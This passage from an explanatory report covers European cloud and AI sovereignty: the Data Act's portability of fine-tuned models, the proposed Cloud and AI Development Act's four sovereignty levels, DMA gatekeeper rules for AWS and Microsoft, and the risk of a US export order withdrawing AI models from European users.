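| Logs of its own requests | Mostly, though the provider may hold back details of its internal workings | Yes, as test material |
| Examples it used for fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, to train again |
| A fine-tuned version of Claude or GPT | Probably not | None |
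| A fine-tuned version of an open-weight model | Probably, if the model's licence allows it | None, but the bank can run the same model elsewhere |

The fine-tuned versions of Claude and GPT are the hardest case. The bank's examples shaped these models, so the bank could argue that its use of the service generated them. But most of the weights are still the developers', who keep them secret. Some training methods store the changes in a small separate file, but even if the bank obtained that file, it couldn't use it without the original model.

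The right probably also applies to a developer's own interface, because the law defines cloud services broadly enough to include software that customers use over a network. A bank that buys directly from Anthropic could then demand its prompts and logs too. It would do better to keep its own copies from the start, as BaFin advises, because using the right to export them would be slow during an outage.

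### Four levels of sovereignty

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US export-control order that removed Claude Fable 5. The Commission wanted to address a shortage of data centres in the EU and dependence on a few foreign cloud providers, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). One aim is to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

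The proposal sorts cloud and AI services into four levels by how well they resist foreign control. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises them:

1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The provider can demonstrate independence from countries outside the EU.
3. The provider also meets criteria for EU ownership, control and staff.
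4. The whole supply chain is transparent and under control, with no interference from outside the EU.

Level 1 would not have helped in June, when the order removed Claude Fable 5 from AWS's Stockholm region too.

The rules would apply to public bodies when they buy cloud services and AI systems, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that member states would have to assess the risks of foreign control for critical public services and choose a level for each. A tax office might have to buy at level 3, for example, while a private bank would face no such requirement. The Commission could later extend the duty to assess these risks through delegated acts, without a new law, according to Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework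 Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026).

Even for public bodies, the effect may be modest. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* says that the large American clouds can still compete at the two lower levels, where most public-sector demand is. It is hard to see how an American company could show real independence from the United States, so level 2 must be less demanding than its short description suggests. Buyers may also award points for benefits to the EU, but only up to 15 of 120 in a tender, so a European bidder that was clearly worse on price or quality would probably still lose.

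The upper levels are a bigger obstacle. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, conceded that American firms would find the highest ones very difficult to reach while the US CLOUD Act remains in force. That law lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the data is stored abroad.

The act was still a proposal in August 2026, when Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) appeared, and there is no sign that it has become law since. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to it, and they can change the levels. The Data Act took about 22 months from proposal to adoption. At that pace, the new act would pass in spring 2028, and its duties would apply later.

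### Costs, choice and who controls the model

In *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accuses Amazon and Microsoft of locking in customers and extracting rents from European businesses and governments. It expects the DMA to improve Europe's competitiveness, resilience and sovereignty. In *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA*, Woollacott (2026) reports that Ribera promised "more choice and fairer prices".

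Amazon's associate general counsel, Andrew DeVore, wrote that the gatekeeper designation for cloud services could deter investment in infrastructure, slow access to AI and raise costs for European organisations, Faisal reports. Amazon had made the same argument about investment in June, according to IT Pro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks deterring European investment and innovation*.

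Neither side seems to have published a figure for the DMA's effect on cloud customers' bills. In an example with invented percentages, a 2% price rise would cost a bank that spends €10 million a year on AWS €200,000. If easier switching let the bank negotiate a further 3% off, it would save €300,000 and come out ahead. The first compliance summaries, due by June 2027, won't include real percentages, but prices in contracts that customers sign after that date might provide them.

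Kirkwood writes that a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing. Customers who could have moved quickly to another cloud might have lost less. But a second cloud gives the bank little protection against Anthropic's own decisions, so the DMA and the Data Act help most when the bank uses its new freedom to reach a different model.

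The model layer causes the most trouble over sovereignty. A common objection to hosting American models in Europe is that the developer, and through it the US government, still controls them. The events of June 2026 support this objection for models that an American cloud runs in Europe. A European company running its own copy of Claude under licence would be slightly better off, because nobody in the United States could switch off its machines. But the June order also covered re-exports and transfers, so the company might have broken American law by continuing to serve customers. Anthropic could also end the licence or stop supplying new versions.

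European hosting can solve other problems. If a European company owns and runs the data centre, it keeps running when an American cloud has an outage, and the US CLOUD Act gives American authorities less power over the data there. A hospital may care more about who can read its patients' records than about losing access to an AI model for three weeks.

The proposed law's effect would depend on whether assessors treat the model's developer as part of the supply chain. If they look only at the cloud company, a French-owned cloud that offered Claude might reach level 3, even though a single US government order could still remove the model. If they include the developer, level 4 would rule out Claude, GPT and Gemini. A ministry that needed level 4 would have to use Mistral's models or an open-weight model on European machines. It would get weaker answers, but Washington could not withdraw the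 model.
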